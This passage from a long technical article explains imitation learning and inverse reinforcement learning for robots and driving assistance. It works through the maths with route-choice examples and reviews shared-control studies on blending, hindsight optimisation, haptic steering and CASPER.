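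A steering angle is harder to copy than a choice between left and right, because the copied angle is never exactly correct. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that copying errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run when actions are continuous, whereas they grow at most polynomially when actions are discrete. If an error doubled at every step, a deviation of one millimetre would exceed a metre after ten steps. Exponential growth is possible even with a stable machine, in which disturbances die away when nobody touches the controls. The proof uses two machines, each with an expert whose corrections steady that machine but would destabilise the other. There are too few recordings to tell which machine the learner has, and a policy that copies the corrections will make one of the two unstable.

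The theorem covers smooth policies without elaborate randomness, whatever algorithm produced them. It therefore applies to IRL if the program has no information about the machine beyond the recordings. IRL's advantage over copying then depends on the model of the machine that the designer supplies. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that copying works when the expert's recordings are spread widely enough, which is a reason to record some untidy driving.

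Robot policies usually predict actions in chunks. The policy observes the scene once and outputs the next k actions, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy observes the scene again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that long enough chunks stop errors from growing with the length of the run, provided the robot is stable on its own.

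Stability only partly explains why chunks help. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A policy that chose every action from an observation several steps old did at least as well as one that used chunks. The demonstrators' actions were also easier to predict from old observations than from the current one, and easiest from the observation ten steps earlier. Where a fixed delay did not explain the whole benefit, chunking acted like an ensemble of policies with different delays.

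The delay also affects IRL, because most IRL methods assume that people respond to the current state. A program that leaves out the delay, as Obermayer and Muckler's method did, therefore attributes late reactions to the person's preferences.

### What current robots and cars do

Copying demonstrations, with corrections added, is now the standard way to train a capable robot. According to Lazzati and colleagues, virtually all state-of-the-art robot policies clone behaviour in chunks of actions. Physical Intelligence describes its version in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). The model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. Its initial training used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and several kinds of robot.

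The robot then practised by attempting tasks on its own. People labelled the outcomes, and an expert operator sometimes took over to correct a mistake. A second network learned from these data to predict how many steps remained until success. Suppose it predicts 40 steps, and ten steps later it predicts 25. The robot got 15 steps closer in 10 steps, so those actions did 5 steps better than expected. The training program labels each action according to whether this gain is large enough, and the policy learns to copy all the actions, good and bad, along with their labels. At run time the designers set the label to "good". On some of the hardest tasks, this practice more than doubled the number of tasks finished in a given time and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The company has since presented a newer model in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues,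 2026).

The objective in π∗0.6 is to finish the task, preferably quickly. Engineers wrote it rather than inferring it from the demonstrators. It works for making espresso, where success is easy to recognise and speed is a reasonable tie-breaker, but it doesn't capture how much room a driver wants to leave beside a parked van.

Published research on driving follows a similar order. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes an initial stage of imitation followed by several families of refinement methods, including one that learns from comparisons between candidate manoeuvres. *SimWAM* (2026) trains a driving policy on expert trajectories and then improves it by reinforcement learning, on the grounds that imitation limits the policy to demonstrated behaviour and reflects driving quality only indirectly.

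*Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) lists causal confusion, along with compounding errors, as a fault of imitation. For example, a program might learn to brake when a dashboard light is on, because the light comes on whenever the driver brakes. One remedy is to find the scenes in which the policy crashes and train on them again. Another is reinforcement learning, but without constraints it tended to amplify the policy's conservative habits and suppress its other ones. These papers describe research systems, and cars on sale may work differently.

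Copying demonstrations suits a robot that works alone and has a huge supply of them. An assistance system usually has far fewer demonstrations, and its user can take it into states that no demonstrator visited, so it benefits more from inferring an objective.

### The inference loop

Most IRL programs follow the same loop:

1. The designer chooses the features.
2. The program proposes a weight for each feature.
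3. It solves for the behaviour that those weights imply, using the model of the machine.
4. It compares that behaviour with the recordings.
5. It adjusts the weights and returns to step 3, until the two are close enough.

The third step takes most of the computing time, because every change of weights poses a new planning problem. The comparison in the fourth step usually involves only feature averages, such as the mean distance driven or the mean number of close passes. With a weighted sum of features, these averages are enough to determine the score. Gammelli and colleagues give the short proof. If μ lists a policy's average feature totals, its expected reward is w·μ, so for any weights of length 1 or less

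|w·μ(learned) − w·μ(expert)| ≤ ‖μ(learned) − μ(expert)‖

If a policy's averages are within 0.1 of the expert's, its score is therefore within 0.1 of the expert's too. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm relies on this guarantee.

A small example shows how the methods differ. A driver can take three routes to work, and a recording of 100 drives gives these counts:

| Route | Length | Close passes of obstacles | Drives |
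|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| B | 12 | 0 | 70 |
| C | 14 | 0 | 10 |

On average, a drive has a length of 11.8 and makes 0.4 close passes. The designer assumes that the cost of a route is w_L times its length plus w_O times its close passes. The program has to find the two weights.

### The maximum-margin method

If all 100 drives had taken route B, the maximum-margin method would find the weights that make B's weighted total lower than every alternative's by the largest margin. It limits the size of the weights, here to w_L² + w_O² ≤ 1, because otherwise doubling them would double the margin. The resulting weights would be 0.45 per unit of length and 0.89 per close pass, which make B's total 0.89 lower than both A's and C's.

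The basic method fails on the actual recordings. The average cost of the recorded drives is a weighted average of the costs of A, B and C, so it can't be lower than the lowest of the three. The best possible margin is therefore 0, which the program can reach by setting both weights to zero. Gammelli and colleagues describe a fix called maximum margin planning, by Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich. It allows the demonstrator to fall short of the required margin but penalizes the shortfall, and it requires a wider margin over behaviour that differs more from the demonstration.

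Scobee used a maximum-margin method for steering assistance. He divided the road map into square tiles, made each tile a separate feature, and added a term that penalised paths for leaving the expert's tiles. The designer therefore does not have to think of features such as distance from the kerb. But each weight applies to only one place on one map, so the program would have to learn new weights for a different road.

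### The maximum-entropy method

Ziebart and his colleagues built variation between drives into the method itself. They looked for a probability distribution over trajectories that reproduces the recorded feature averages. In most problems many distributions do so, and the method picks the one with the greatest entropy,

H = −Σ P(ξ) ln P(ξ)

where the sum runs over all trajectories ξ. Entropy is greatest when the probabilities are as even as the constraints allow, so this choice adds no preference beyond what the averages require. To maximise it, attach a multiplier w to each feature average and set the derivative to zero. The result is

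P(ξ) = e^(−cost(ξ)) / Z, with cost(ξ) = w·φ(ξ)

Here φ(ξ) lists the trajectory's feature totals, and Z is the sum of e^(−cost) over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the same model of a noisily optimal demonstrator, written with a cost instead of a reward. The multipliers are the weights of the objective.

The program finds the weights by making the recorded drives as probable as it can. The average log-probability of the recordings is

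ℓ(w) = −w·φ̄(recorded) − ln Z(w)

and its gradient is

∂ℓ/∂w = φ̄(model) − φ̄(recorded)

where φ̄ stands for a feature average. If the model passes obstacles more often than the driver did, close passes are too cheap and their weight should rise. With rewards in place of costs, the sign flips.

For the three routes, both weights start at zero. The model then gives each route a probability of one third, so its average length is 12 and its average number of close passes is 0.67, against 11.8 and 0.4 in the recordings. The differences are 0.20 and 0.27. Adding half of each to the weights gives 0.10 and 0.13, and the routes' probabilities become 34, 36 and 30 per cent. The average length falls to 11.92, but the average number of close passes rises slightly to 0.68, because penalising length favours the short route A. The next round therefore raises the obstacle weight by more than twice as much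 as the length weight. The function ℓ has a single peak here, so small steps will reach it.

In such a small problem the answer also follows directly from the counts. Routes B and C differ only by 2 units of length, and the driver chose them 70 and 10 times:

2w_L = ln(70/10), so w_L ≈ 0.97

Route A is 2 units shorter than B but has 2 close passes, and the driver chose them 20 and 70 times:

2w_O − 2w_L = ln(70/20), so w_O ≈ 0.97 + 0.63 = 1.60

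With these weights, the model takes the three routes in exactly 20, 70 and 10 per cent of drives. The weights penalise one close pass as much as 1.64 extra units of length. The calculation assumes that the driver deliberately traded safety for distance on the 20 drives by route A, but the weights would be the same if the driver had overlooked the obstacles on those days.

If all 100 drives had taken route B, the weights would have grown without limit, because larger weights would always have made B more probable. The maximum-entropy method therefore needs some variation in the recordings, or a limit on the weights.

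Real problems have too many trajectories to list. With three steering choices at each of 20 steps there are already about 3.5 billion. The program avoids listing them by working backwards from the end of the task, one state at a time:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ e^Q(s,a), summed over the actions a

π(a|s) = e^(Q(s,a) − V(s))

where s′ is the next state and R is the negative of the cost. At the junction where the three routes part, Q is −12.93 for A, −11.68 for B and −13.62 for C, so V is −11.32. The probability of choosing B is e^(−11.68 + 11.32), or 0.70, as before. An ordinary value function would take the best of the three, −11.68. This one is slightly higher because it counts all the options.

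These equations are exact when the result of every action is certain. Scobee notes that chance events, such as a wheel slipping, require a refinement called maximum causal entropy.

### Why many objectives fit the same behaviour

Suppose that route C did not exist and the recording contained only the 20 drives by A and the 70 by B. The single equation left is

w_O − w_L = 0.63

Weights of 0.10 and 0.73 satisfy the condition, and so do 0.97 and 1.60. Both pairs predict that the driver takes B in 78 per cent of drives. The pair −0.50 and 0.13 also satisfies it, but the negative weight would mean that the driver enjoys long trips.

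The choice between the two pairs of weights matters on a new road. Suppose avoiding one close pass there takes a detour of 4 units. Under the first pair, the detour has a penalty of 0.40 and the close pass 0.73, so the best plan is to take the detour. Under the second pair, the penalties are 3.89 and 1.60, so the best plan is to accept the close pass. A million more drives by routes A and B would not determine which pair is right, because choosing between those routes always means weighing 2 extra units of length against 2 close passes. Ten drives by route C were enough because C changes the length without changing the number of close passes.

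Some changes to an objective don't affect any choice between routes with the same start and end. One is adding 5 to the score of every route. Another is adding 3 points for entering a district and subtracting 3 for leaving it, since the two cancel on any trip that passes through. The recordings can't show whether such terms are present. These terms become harmful when the machine uses the learned objective elsewhere, for example on a trip that ends inside the district.

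The practical remedy is to record people in situations that offer different trade-offs. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that two environments can be enough if actions have sufficiently different effects in them. These proofs assume that the designer has listed the right features. The paper's own method cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then selects the ones where demonstrations would most reduce the remaining uncertainty. In the paper's experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. A driving simulator makes it easy to vary the environment, since changing the road surface costs much less than another hour of a skilled driver's time.

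### The assumed noise level

The maximum-entropy formula contains a hidden assumption about how erratic the driver is. A more general form is

P(ξ) ∝ e^(−β·cost(ξ))

where a large β describes a driver who rarely strays from the best route. The three-route calculation used β = 1. With β = 2 the weights would be 0.49 and 0.80, half as large, and every probability would stay the same. The recordings only determine β times the weights. For a machine that just picks the cheapest route, the choice of β makes no difference.

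That holds in the simplest case, with one noise level for all the drives and no outside limit on the weights. It fails when the recordings combine drivers with different noise levels. Two drivers might both have weights of 1 for length and 1.5 for close passes, but one is careful (β = 2) and the other erratic (β = 0.5). If each contributes half of the recordings, routes A, B and C get 21, 69 and 10 per cent of the drives, almost the same as in the earlier example. A program that assumes a single noise level of 1 will infer weights of 0.96 and 1.54. These weights make a close pass equivalent to 1.61 units of length, when it is equivalent to 1.5 for both drivers.

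The noise level also matters when the designer adds a term by hand, such as a penalty of 50 for a collision. Halving the learned weights doubles the size of that penalty relative to them. Villin and colleagues assume in their theory that the noise level is known, and they show that a wrong value adds an error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal under the assumed model.

### Keeping several candidates

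The Bayesian version of IRL gives every candidate set of weights a probability instead of choosing one:

P(w | recordings) ∝ P(recordings | w) · P(w)

P(w) is what the designer believed beforehand, and the other factor usually comes from the noisily optimal model. In an example that uses only the drives by B or C, the length weight is either 0.5 or 1, and both values seemed equally likely at the start. After eight drives, seven by B and one by C, the weight of 1 has a probability of 62 per cent. After 80 drives in the same proportion, it has more than 99 per cent. Scobee describes a shortcut that keeps only the most probable goal, which would be the same in both cases, although the evidence is far weaker after eight drives. With the full distribution, an assistance system can hold back when plausible objectives call for different actions. The distribution also shows when the recordings are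 uninformative. If the driver only ever chose between A and B, the data would determine only the difference between the two weights, and everything else would depend on the designer's prior belief. Calculating the distribution takes computing time, since the program has to work out the behaviour implied by each candidate it considers.

### Continuous steering and arm motion

A steering wheel can follow infinitely many paths, so the sum Z becomes an integral that a program can rarely calculate exactly. A common solution is to approximate the cost near the recorded path by a quadratic function, for which the integral has a known answer. Inga, Köpf and colleagues, in *Individual Human Behavior Identification Using an Inverse Reinforcement Learning Method*, used this approach. The log-probability of the recorded inputs u is then

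ln P(u) ≈ −½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ ln det H + constant

The vector g contains the slope of the total cost with respect to each input, including that input's effect on later states, and the matrix H contains the curvature.

With a single input and a cost of w(u − m)², the slope is 2w(u − m) and the curvature is 2w. The first term is then −w(u − m)², the negative of the difference between the recorded input's cost and the lowest possible cost. The second term is larger for weights that make nearby alternatives clearly worse. Without it, the program could set all the weights to zero, and every path would be optimal.

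This method never has to solve for the best behaviour, which removes the slowest step of the loop. The demonstration also needs to be close only to the best of the nearby paths, not the best path overall. But the program learns nothing from options further away. If a driver passes a parked van on the left, the program can use an approximation around that path to learn how much room the driver likes to leave, but not why they didn't pass on the right.

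Inga and colleagues had five people turn a steering wheel for 90 seconds to keep a marker on a moving reference line. The cost had three features: the squared tracking error, the squared speed of the wheel and the squared torque. Only the ratios between weights affect the best path, so they scaled the torque weight to 1:

| Person | Weight on tracking error | Weight on wheel speed |
|---|---|---|
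| 1 | 28.8 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 14.2 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 24.3 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 14.7 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 22.9 | 0.22 |

People 1, 3 and 5 form one group and people 2 and 4 another. The weights distinguish the groups much better than the individuals. A person's own weights gave the closest match to their steering for only two of the five people. For the other three, the weights of someone else in the same group did slightly better. The comparison also used the same 90 seconds that the program had learned from, so it doesn't show how well the weights would predict a new drive.

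Some of the behaviour did not match the model under any weights. After the reference jumped, people sometimes stopped short of it and sometimes didn't. The model's torque also jumped whenever the reference did, because the model leaves out the time an arm takes to move. Inga and colleagues suggest adding a model of the arm.

They conclude from the higher error weights that people 1, 3 and 5 were more skilled at the task. But the weight on tracking error is supposed to measure how much a person cares about accuracy. Person 2 may have wanted to follow the line just as closely as person 1 but been less able to. A steering assistant that adopted person 2's weights would tolerate the errors that person 2 needed help with.

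## Turning the inferred objective into help

A robot working alone can carry out whatever behaviour scores best under its objective, but an assistance system has to act while a person is giving commands, usually without knowing exactly what that person is trying to do. For example, someone operating a robot arm may be reaching for any of three objects on a table. The system therefore needs a model of the user to infer which object they want, an objective to decide how the arm should reach it, and a rule for combining its own choice with the user's command. IRL can supply the model and the objective, though some of the best-known systems use hand-written guesses for both.

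### Predicting one goal and blending

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that one formula covers most earlier methods of helping the operator of a robot arm. If U is the arm position that the user commands for the next moment, and P is the position that the system predicts they would want, the arm moves to

(1 − α)U + αP

Blending combines the user's command with the system's command, P, using a weight α on P that can change from moment to moment. A force field around obstacles is equivalent to blending with a constant α. For a virtual fixture, P is the user's command shifted onto the preferred path. If a system completes the grasp by itself once the hand is near the object, α switches from 0 to 1. The designer has to compute P and choose α.

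To compute P, the system predicts the user's goal and then plans a movement towards it. The simplest prediction is the object nearest to the hand. A better one uses the path so far, on the assumption that the user is noisily optimal, the same model that underlies maximum-entropy IRL. Let S be the starting point, U the current point, C the cost of the path already travelled and C* the lowest possible cost between two points. If every goal seemed equally likely at the start, the probability of goal G is proportional to e^(−detour), where

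detour = C(S→U) + C*(U→G) − C*(S→G)

If the hand has travelled 30 centimetres, a cup that was 50 centimetres away at the start may now be 40 away, and a bottle that was 80 away may now be 52 away. Continuing straight to the cup would make the whole path 20 centimetres longer than the direct route, while continuing to the bottle would add only 2. At a cost of 1 per 10 centimetres, the probability that the person wants the bottle is 86 per cent, although the cup is nearer.

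IRL can learn C from recordings when the space of movements is small. For the robot arm, Dragan and Srinivasa instead guessed a simple cost, the sum of squared speeds, and it still identified the right object for much more of each movement than the nearest-object rule did. But some users moved one joint at a time, which looks like a detour under any cost based on length, and Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that prediction needs a better model of how people operate robots. They also point out that the cost used for prediction need not match the one used to plan the arm's movement. People's commands reflect the awkwardness of the controls, and a designer could learn the planning cost separately by having users guide the arm by hand along the path they want.

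The value of α should depend on how confident the system is in its prediction. Dragan and Srinivasa measured confidence by distance:

c = max(0, 1 − d/D)

where d is the distance to the predicted object and D a limit beyond which confidence is zero. They then compared two ways of using it. Under timid assistance, α rises with confidence but stops short of 1, so the user always keeps some influence. Under aggressive assistance, the system takes over completely as soon as confidence passes a threshold.

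Eight students tried both. Body-tracking software turned each student's arm posture into a command for the robot's arm, and the task was to grasp the farther of two objects. In half of the trials, the researchers told the system which object the student wanted. In the other half, the system assumed the student wanted the nearer object until the student's hand was closer to the correct one. The target was either easy to reach or at the edge of what the interface allowed.

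A task took about 28 seconds on average. Wrong predictions added 30.1 seconds and hard targets added 22.9. Aggressive assistance was 19.4 seconds slower than timid assistance overall, but the researchers had arranged for the predictions to be wrong in half the trials. When the target was hard and the prediction right, all eight participants were faster with aggressive assistance. From these data, Dragan and Srinivasa estimate that aggressive assistance saves time overall if the system is wrong in fewer than 16 per cent of tasks. At that break-even point, a wrong prediction loses about five times as much time as a right one saves (0.84/0.16).

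Users mostly preferred whichever help was faster, with a correlation of 0.66 between preference and time. Opinions were split on easy tasks when the prediction was correct. Some users chose timid help, although it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. Others followed the robot's movement without realising that it had taken over. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute earlier studies' disagreement about whether people like autonomy to task difficulty, since users had welcomed it on a complicated planning task and rejected it for simple grasping. Eight students are too few to establish the 16 per cent threshold, but the large penalty for confident mistakes is easy to believe, because the user has to notice the mistake and then overcome it.

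### How two safe commands make a collision

Trautman (2015) pointed out in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* that the average of two safe commands can be unsafe. Better prediction of the goal doesn't remove this fault in blending. Suppose an obstacle ahead covers every heading from 8 degrees left to 8 degrees right. The driver steers 15 degrees left, which is safe. The machine finds a slightly shorter way round on the other side and computes 20 degrees right, which is also safe. With α at 0.5, the vehicle heads 2.5 degrees right, into the obstacle.

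Changing α doesn't help much. Every value between 0.2 and about 0.66 leads to a collision. Above that range, the machine overrides a driver who was doing nothing wrong. Below it, the vehicle misses the obstacle, but the machine only steers it closer to the obstacle than the driver would have alone.

The trouble starts when the machine reduces its options to the single best one before it takes the driver into account. Trautman's alternative, probabilistic shared control, keeps all of them. It scores each pair of a possible user path h and a possible machine path f by

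p(h) · p(f) · e^(−(h − f)²/2γ)

and carries out the f from the best pair. Here p(h) is a forecast of what the user will do, p(f) is high for safe and efficient paths and close to zero for paths that hit something, and γ sets how far the machine may depart from the user. In the example, let the machine give the right-hand gap a weight of 0.6 and the left-hand gap, also centred on 20 degrees, a weight of 0.4. Each gap has a variance of 9, and γ is 100. Multiplying each weight by its agreement with the driver's 15 degrees left gives 0.36 for the left gap and 0.002 for the right one. The vehicle goes about 19.6 degrees left, which is the driver's side of the obstacle but with more clearance.

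Trautman proved that ordinary blending is the special case of this method in which p(h) and p(f) each have a single peak. In that case α is γ/(γ + σ²), where σ² is the variance of the machine's plan. With more than one peak, the blend is in general no longer the best compromise between safety, efficiency and agreement with the user. He also objects to predicting a goal from the user's input, planning for that goal and then averaging the plan with the same input, because this counts the input twice.

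Designers often add a safeguard that ignores unsafe commands. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (Trautman, 2016) describes a case where this backfires. A crowd is waiting for a lift, and a robot has to reach the service lift behind them. The operator hears that the lift is coming, knows the crowd is about to clear, and steers straight ahead. The safeguard treats this as a collision course and sends the robot to the edge of the corridor, where the moving crowd traps it. Probabilistic shared control would have kept the path through the crowd as an unlikely option, and the operator's command would have made it the preferred one. The safeguard works in another of the paper's cases, where a startled driver looks up from a phone and jerks the wheel towards oncoming traffic.

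Neither paper includes an experiment on shared control, and the 2015 paper states this. The collision follows from arithmetic, so no experiment is needed to show it. Whether the alternative works depends on p(f), because the user's command cannot add support to a path that the machine's model has ruled out. *Robot Trajectron V2* notes that other researchers have since applied the framework to wheelchair navigation.

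### Helping towards several goals at once

Systems that wait for a confident prediction before helping also waste the time they spend waiting. Often one movement would help the user whichever goal they have in mind. If three cups stand together at the far end of a table, the arm can start moving towards that end straight away.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, built a system on this idea. It computes a probability b(g) for each goal g from the user's inputs alone, because counting its own movements as evidence would make it ever surer of its first guess. For each goal it also has a function Q_g(x,u,a), the total cost still to come if the arm is in state x, the user commands u, the machine adds a, and the machine acts perfectly for that goal afterwards. It then looks for the action with the lowest average:

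Q(b,u,a) = Σ b(g) Q_g(x,u,a), summed over the goals g

Imagine that two cups stand 40 centimetres ahead of the hand, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 to the right, and that the system tries to minimise the expected remaining distance to the cup the user wants. Moving 10 centimetres straight ahead leaves 31.6 centimetres to either cup. Moving 10 centimetres towards the left cup leaves 31.2 to that one and 32.7 to the other, an average of 32.0 if both are equally likely. Moving straight ahead is therefore better in that case, and the system can start without knowing which cup the user wants. Moving towards the left cup becomes better once the probability that the user wants it passes about 74 per cent. If the hand is exactly midway between the cups, no movement brings it closer to both, and the system has to wait for the user.

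The name "hindsight optimisation" comes from a simplifying assumption that the goal will become known at the very next step. A perfect planner would consider how its belief about the goal might change and what it could do to learn more, but this is far too slow to compute for continuous arm movements. The method is fast enough to update the arm's movement 50 times a second, but it never moves the arm just to gather information. That would be a serious weakness in a robot working alone, but here the user keeps supplying information, and people find it annoying when a machine moves them around to get information from them.

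An object usually has several acceptable grasps. The system computes a cost for each grasp and uses the lowest as the object's cost, so the user doesn't have to choose a grasp before getting help.

The paper describes the model of the user as "usually learned from user demonstrations", but the cost function in the experiments was written by hand. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) give this function in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, the longer account of the work. Each step has a fixed cost while the hand is further than a distance δ from a grasp position, and within δ the cost shrinks in proportion to distance. They chose this function because they had seen people move quickly towards an object and then slow down to line up the hand. They used it both to predict the goal and to choose the help. They call it "by no means the best cost function",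 and it has no term for obstacles. The method would work with any cost function whose Q_g can be computed, including one from IRL, so the results are more informative about how to use an objective than about how to learn one.

### The grasping and feeding studies

Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, each once with hindsight optimisation and once with a blending method based on Dragan and Srinivasa's. They were faster with hindsight optimisation (p = 0.006) and moved the joysticks less (p = 0.021), but they did not prefer it. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (strong preference for blending) to 7 (strong preference for hindsight optimisation), though with ten people this was not significantly different from the neutral 4. They felt significantly more in control with blending. One participant was faster with hindsight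 optimisation but disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

The joystick recordings suggest why opinions differed. Some of the people who liked the system let it control most of the movement and gave only enough input to direct it to the right object. Those who preferred blending often pushed against the system's movements. In one such case, the user would have opposed the movement even if the system had been given the goal, so the hand-written cost function produced a path the user didn't want. IRL from that user's own recordings might have helped.

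The feeding study used a harder task and a robot arm sold as an aid for disabled people. Participants had to line up a fork over one of three bites of food. Their joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so they pressed a button to switch between three modes, for six directions in all. Of the 23 able-bodied people recruited, 22 provided usable data. They made five attempts with each of four methods: controlling the arm directly, blending, hindsight optimisation, and a fully autonomous arm that chose the bite itself.

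Compared with direct control, blending reduced joystick movement but made no significant difference to success, time or the number of mode switches. Its predictor's confidence was high enough for it to help only 31 per cent of the time, and took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach the threshold. By then the user had finished the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards, and one participant said that "most of the hard work was done by me."

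Hindsight optimisation turned the fork and moved it towards the plate from the start, because all three bites required both. People succeeded more often and finished faster with it than with blending or direct control. Eight of the 22 participants never switched modes. Unlike in the grasping study, participants ranked it above blending (p = 0.006), although they again felt less in control. This change in ranking fits Dragan and Srinivasa's finding that people accept more help when a task is hard.

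The 31 per cent figure depends on how the designers measured confidence and where they set the threshold, so it doesn't describe blending in general. With a lower threshold, the system would have started helping earlier and been wrong more often. The study establishes that the timing of help matters more than the amount. Blending helped most at the end, when people could already manage well by themselves.

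The fully autonomous arm was fastest, but it sometimes served the wrong food, and on average people ranked it below direct control, though the difference was not significant. Hindsight optimisation had a slightly higher average success rate than full autonomy, apparently because users corrected small errors in the camera's estimate of where the bites were. They had to struggle to do so because the system kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place. It considered several possible goals but only one possible position for each, so the users' corrections could never change its estimate of the position.

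### From recorded driving to a push on the handle

With haptic assistance, the person decides how far to give way to the machine's push, so the machine doesn't need a formula for combining their two commands. This avoids Trautman's collision in its original form, because a driver passing an obstacle on the left can resist a push to the right.

Scobee built a steering assistant of this kind that, unlike the arm systems above, learned its objective from demonstrations. One of the researchers drove the simulated car up the map without assistance, several times on each road. The maximum-margin program then learned a reward for each tile of the map. It started by comparing the demonstrated paths with those of a random policy. After each round, it computed the best policy for the latest rewards, added that policy's paths to the comparison and solved for the rewards again.

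To steer, the assistant needs to know where each tile leads, so the program computes a value function from the rewards. Values at the tile centres aren't enough for a car that can be anywhere on the map, so the program interpolates between them. The best heading is then the one that takes the car to the point with the highest value:

u* = argmax V(next position)

The assistant predicts where the car will be after the driver's reaction time if the heading stays the same, and picks the best heading for that position. If it used the car's current position, its push would always be late, because the car moves on before the driver has felt the push and turned the handle. People in pilot trials noticed this lag. The assistant searches only within 22.5 degrees of the driver's current heading, because a limited push can't turn a hand much further in the time available. If the driver is steering at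 30 degrees and the best heading is −10 degrees, the assistant aims for 7.5 degrees.

The push behaves like a damped spring between the driver's heading u_H and the assistant's target u_A:

F = limit( −K(u_H − u_A) − B(u_H − previous u_H) )

K is the stiffness of the spring, B is a damping term that resists sudden movements, and the limit keeps the torque comfortable and safe. Suppose K = 1, B = 0.5 and the limit is 15, in arbitrary units. If the driver has just turned from 33 degrees to 30 and the target is 10, the spring contributes −20 and the damping +1.5. The total of −18.5 exceeds the limit, so the handle pushes toward the target with the maximum torque of 15.

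### A study with right and wrong objectives

Scobee tested the assistant with 12 graduate students, who steered by turning the handle of a force-feedback device. The easy road needed about 45 degrees of wrist rotation and the hard road about 90, close to the limit of a comfortable range. Each road had a right objective, learned on the road the participants would drive, and a wrong one, learned on a version that was wider in places. The wrong objective was mostly sensible, but in a few places it treated the verge as road.

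Every participant drove each of the four combinations six times, three with haptic assistance and three with input mixing, both using the same learned values. In input mixing, α was 1, so the car took the best heading within 22.5 degrees of the participant's and ignored the exact command. The study recorded how often the car left the road and, as a rough measure of effort, how far people turned the handle in total. The table shows which kind of assistance did better.

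| Road and objective | Car left the road less | Less handle movement | Users preferred | Users felt more in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, right | No difference reported | Mixing (p < 0.001) | Neither (p = 0.30) | Neither (p = 0.37) |
| Hard, right | Mixing (p < 0.05) | No difference reported | Neither (p = 0.48) | Haptic (p < 0.05) |
| Easy, wrong | Haptic (p < 0.05) | No difference reported | Haptic, marginally (p = 0.068) | Haptic (p < 0.05) |
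| Hard, wrong | Haptic (p < 0.01) | Haptic (p < 0.01) | Haptic (p < 0.001) | Haptic (p < 0.001) |

When the objective was right, input mixing did better than haptic assistance wherever their results differed, because it corrected the car immediately instead of relying on the driver to do it. But when the objective was wrong, input mixing steered the car off the road unless people turned the handle a long way. Haptic assistance gave the same wrong guidance, but people could see the road and override it. Scobee had expected users to prefer input mixing when the objective was right, but they didn't.

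A sample of 12 people is small, but it can support the strongest results. With 12 pairs of scores, the test Scobee used can reach p < 0.001 only if at least 11 people favor the same kind of assistance, so the preference for haptic assistance in the last row was nearly unanimous. The weaker results need more caution, because a table of 16 comparisons would produce about one result at p < 0.05 by chance even if the two kinds of assistance were equally good.

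The study also compared haptic assistance only with the most forceful form of input mixing. An α of 0.5 would have given participants a better chance of keeping the car on the road when the objective was wrong, and they might have liked it more. Dragan and Srinivasa's timid assistance uses this kind of setting. Scobee suggests haptic assistance as an alternative to timid mixing when predictions may well be wrong, but the study didn't compare the two.

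The participants could also always see where the road was. Haptic assistance protects against a wrong objective only if the user knows better than the machine. If the driver is tired or hasn't seen the obstacle, the table's upper rows are a better guide. In those rows, the machine's direct correction kept the car on the hard road more often.

The formula for u* also implicitly assumes that every position of the handle is equally tiring, because it depends only on where the car will go. This is plainly false on the hard road. Suppose a heading of 80 degrees leads to a value of 10.0 and a heading of 60 degrees to a value of 9.5. The assistant will push toward 80 degrees. But if we subtract 0.03 per degree for the effort of turning the wrist, the totals are 7.6 and 7.7, so 60 degrees is better for the person holding the handle.

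The assumption also affects what the program learns from the recordings. A demonstrator whose wrist starts to ache may cut a corner, and a reward that depends only on position can't represent the effect of the ache. The program will instead assign a high reward to the tiles on the inside of the corner. An assistant with those rewards would push towards the inside even for a user who has a steering wheel and no sore wrist. Inga and colleagues had avoided part of this problem by including the squared torque in the cost.

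### Pretrained models in place of parts of the chain

All of these systems worked with a short list of goals or a single known map. In a kitchen, the list would have to include every object and everything people do with it. Recent systems address this problem with models pretrained on large amounts of general data.

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) replaces the goal predictor with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and outputs text. While the user drives a mobile robot by hand, the model uses the camera image to list plausible actions, such as picking up a jar or pouring it into a pan. A second call to the model chooses from the list based on how the robot has moved. This lets the system use common sense that distance measures lack. If a person moves a jar of pasta towards both a laptop and a cooking pot, they probably mean the pot, even when the laptop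 is closer.

Casper makes several of these calls at once and suggests an action only if enough of the answers agree. It then asks the user to confirm by pressing a key, and carries out the action with a routine from a library of skills. The user has full control until they confirm, and the robot then has full control until it finishes the step, so control is never blended.

In a study with 13 able-bodied people and three multi-step household tasks, the results were:

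| Method | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 76.4% | 256.0 s |
| Nearest-goal prediction | 40.3% | 248.0 s |
| Bayesian goal prediction | 45.0% | 253.1 s |
| Casper | 88.9% | 218.5 s |

The two older kinds of prediction left people far worse off than no help, even though Casper supplied the skill needed and the predictions only had to identify the object. Their errors included pouring the pasta into a box of sweetener because the gripper had moved closer to it. This outcome is less surprising given Dragan and Srinivasa's estimate that a wrong guess sets people back several times as much as a correct guess helps them.

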